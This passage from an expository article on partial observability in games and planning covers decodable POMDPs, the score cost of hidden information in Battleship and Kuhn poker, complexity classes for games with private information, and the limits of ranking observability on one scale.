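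*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) proposes a less demanding measure. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from the latest observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. If ρ is 1/2, the chance of at least one correct guess in ten steps is over 99.9%. The agent doesn't know which guess was correct, but it can track how likely each one is, and this summary is small enough for planning in quasipolynomial time. Finding the best ρ also takes only polynomial time, whereas finding the best γ is NP-hard.

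After a miss at the centre of the small board, eight placements remain, so ρ is at most 1/8. On the full board, a miss on the first shot still leaves tens of billions of possible fleet arrangements, so ρ is less than one in ten billion. A ρ this small makes the guarantee useless, even though a simple counting program plays Battleship well.

### How many points the missing information costs

The most direct measure is the difference in score between the best player who sees everything and the best player who doesn't. It correctly excludes irrelevant hidden information, such as which end of a ship is the front. The POBAX tests of memory relied on a similar comparison.

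On the standard Battleship board, a player who could see the enemy fleet would need 17 shots. Nick Berry's counting program took a median of 42 against random fleets, so hiding the ships adds about 25 shots for a good player, or somewhat fewer if a better program exists.

With an opponent, the cost depends on who else can see the hidden information. In Kuhn poker, it can be calculated for three cases:

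| What the players see | First player's average result, in chips |
|---|---|
| Each player sees only their own card | −1/18 |
| Both players see both cards | 0 |
| The first player secretly sees both, and the second plays the equilibrium strategy | +1/3 |

If the cards are face up, the player with the lower card folds and loses one chip, so the results average out to 0. Compared with the ordinary game, the first player gains 1/18 of a chip and the second player loses the same amount. Secretly seeing the opponent's card is worth seven times as much to the first player. These differences don't measure how hard the game is to solve.

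In rock paper scissors, a player who could see the opponent's move in time would win every round. Without that information, the player wins and loses equally often in equilibrium. Hiding the move therefore makes the largest possible difference to the score, yet the solution is simply to choose each option with probability one third.

This measure also requires the best possible score in each version of a game. Nobody knows these scores for large games such as Stratego and Fog of War chess.

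### The hardest cases in theory

Complexity theory describes how quickly the worst-case work needed to solve a type of problem grows as the problem gets larger. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

| Who is playing, and what they see | How the problem is written down | Class | What the class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the state | A list of states | P-complete | Time grows as a fixed power of the size |
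| One agent that observes nothing | A list of states | NP-complete | Checking a plan is quick, but nobody knows a quick way to find one |
| One agent that observes part of the state | A list of states | PSPACE-complete | Memory needs are modest, but the time is probably exponential |
| Two players who see everything | Rules | EXPTIME-complete | The time is certain to be exponential |
| Two players with private information | Rules | Complete for doubly exponential time | The exponent itself grows exponentially |
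| Teams with private information and a limited number of moves | Rules | NEXPTIME-complete | Even checking a plan can take exponential time |
| Teams with private information and no limit on moves | Rules | Undecidable | No program can solve every case |

The single-agent results come from *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987), and the two-player result for private information comes from *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* (Reif, 1984). *Constraint Logic* (Demaine and Hearn) covers the rest and cites proofs that chess, checkers and Go are EXPTIME-complete on boards that can grow without limit.

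For a single agent, planning is hardest when it observes part of the state, and probably easier when it observes nothing. An agent with no observations needs only a fixed list of actions, such as 20 actions for 20 moves. If it sees one of two signals after each move, it may need a different action for every sequence of signals, or over a million entries for the same 20 moves. However, a plan without observations can never score higher than the best plan with them, because an agent can always ignore what it observes.

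Reif found a similar pattern in two-player games. In what he calls blindfold games, the second player cannot change the part of the position that both players see. These games are complete for exponential space, which is probably an easier class than doubly exponential time.

Partial observation can make optimal play hard even after unlimited planning. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that an agent in a POMDP would probably still need an unreasonable amount of memory or computation per move. If the POMDP has no final step, the problem can even be undecidable, and Golowich and colleagues cite a proof that no program can always determine whether some policy reaches a given score, even when later rewards count for less.

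Rows in the table are comparable only if they describe the problem in the same way. The rules of chess on a large board are short, but a list of all the possible positions would be exponentially longer. A program given the whole list could solve the game in time polynomial in its length. *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* (Li, Zanuttini and Ventos, 2025) therefore analyses games written as rules separately from games written as complete trees.

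Hidden information alone does not make a game intractable to solve when the full game tree is given. Koller and Megiddo (1992) showed that two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the tree. If a player can forget, even deciding whether that player can guarantee a given result is NP-hard. The obstacle in poker or Battleship is therefore the size of the tree, as it is in chess.

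Forgetting also explains why team games are so hard. In bridge, two partners share a goal but hold different cards, so together they resemble one player who forgets one hand whenever it is time to play from the other. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this equivalence to turn a team game into an ordinary two-player game. If a game has at most *b* choices per turn, the new representation can be larger than the original tree by a factor of about (*b* + 1)ᵏ⁺¹, where *k* measures how much the teammates' information differs. With three choices per turn, this factor is 64 when *k* is 2 and about four million when *k* is 10. None of the measures above captures this difference between teammates' information.

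A game can be undecidable even on a finite board, where positions must eventually repeat. Demaine and Hearn explain that the players cannot tell when a position has repeated, so they may need to remember the entire game, which has no maximum length.

All these results concern the hardest games of each type, on boards or state lists that can grow indefinitely, so they don't show how hard any particular game is at its normal size.

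### Hard to solve, hard to learn, or hard for people?

A game can be hard to solve exactly, hard for a program to learn, or hard for a program to play better than people do. Seeing less of the game's state affects each kind of difficulty differently.

A game with hidden information can be easier to solve than one without it. Kuhn solved Kuhn poker by hand, even though it hides the opponent's card throughout the betting, while nobody has solved chess, which hides nothing. Berry's counting program showed that good play in Battleship needs much less lookahead than good play in chess. That result concerns playing well rather than solving the game, and it applies only when the ships are placed at random. If an opponent chooses where to hide them, the player also has to find an equilibrium.

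The difficulty of learning a game depends heavily on the method. Ataraxos beat the leading Stratego player, while DeepNash lost to him, even though Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost hundreds of times as much to train. Both programs faced the same amount of hidden information, so that amount cannot explain the difference.

Programs beat top human players at some fully visible games before they did so at games with hidden information. They beat the world champion at chess in 1997, professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017, and the leading Stratego player in 2025. But Go hides nothing either, and no program beat one of its top professionals in an even match until the mid-2010s, much closer in time to the hold'em win than to the chess win.

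Hiding more information can handicap people as well as programs, and it can even favour the program. In Matching Pairs, an ordinary program can store every card that has been turned over, while people forget some of them.

Luck can also make a game look easier than it is, which may have affected the GTBench results. In Long and colleagues' tests of Kuhn poker, a second player who chose at random lost an average of 0.13 chips per hand to an equilibrium opponent, while a perfect player would have won 0.06. Distinguishing a random player from a perfect one with confidence would take well over a hundred hands.

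### One scale or several?

Views of a game form a scale of observability when each view contains everything in the one below it. Tao and colleagues' three views of Battleship, which range from the last result alone to the whole board, are an example. A single agent's best possible score never falls as it moves up this scale. An important division on the scale is between views that contain the whole state and views that don't.

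But many views cannot be ranked this way. Players can see some enemy pieces in Fog of War chess and none in Kriegspiel, but a referee announces checks only in Kriegspiel, so neither game is more observable than the other.

In games with opponents, even a clear increase in information can hurt a player. Turning all the cards face up in Kuhn poker lowers the second player's average winnings by 1/18 of a chip per hand, because they can no longer bluff.

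Luo and colleagues treat observability as one of seven dimensions of a training environment, alongside others such as the number of agents and the types of action. But observability itself covers problems that need different solutions. An agent in the T-maze has to remember a cue, while a rock paper scissors player has to be unpredictable, even though the two hide similar amounts of information (one bit and about 1.6 bits).
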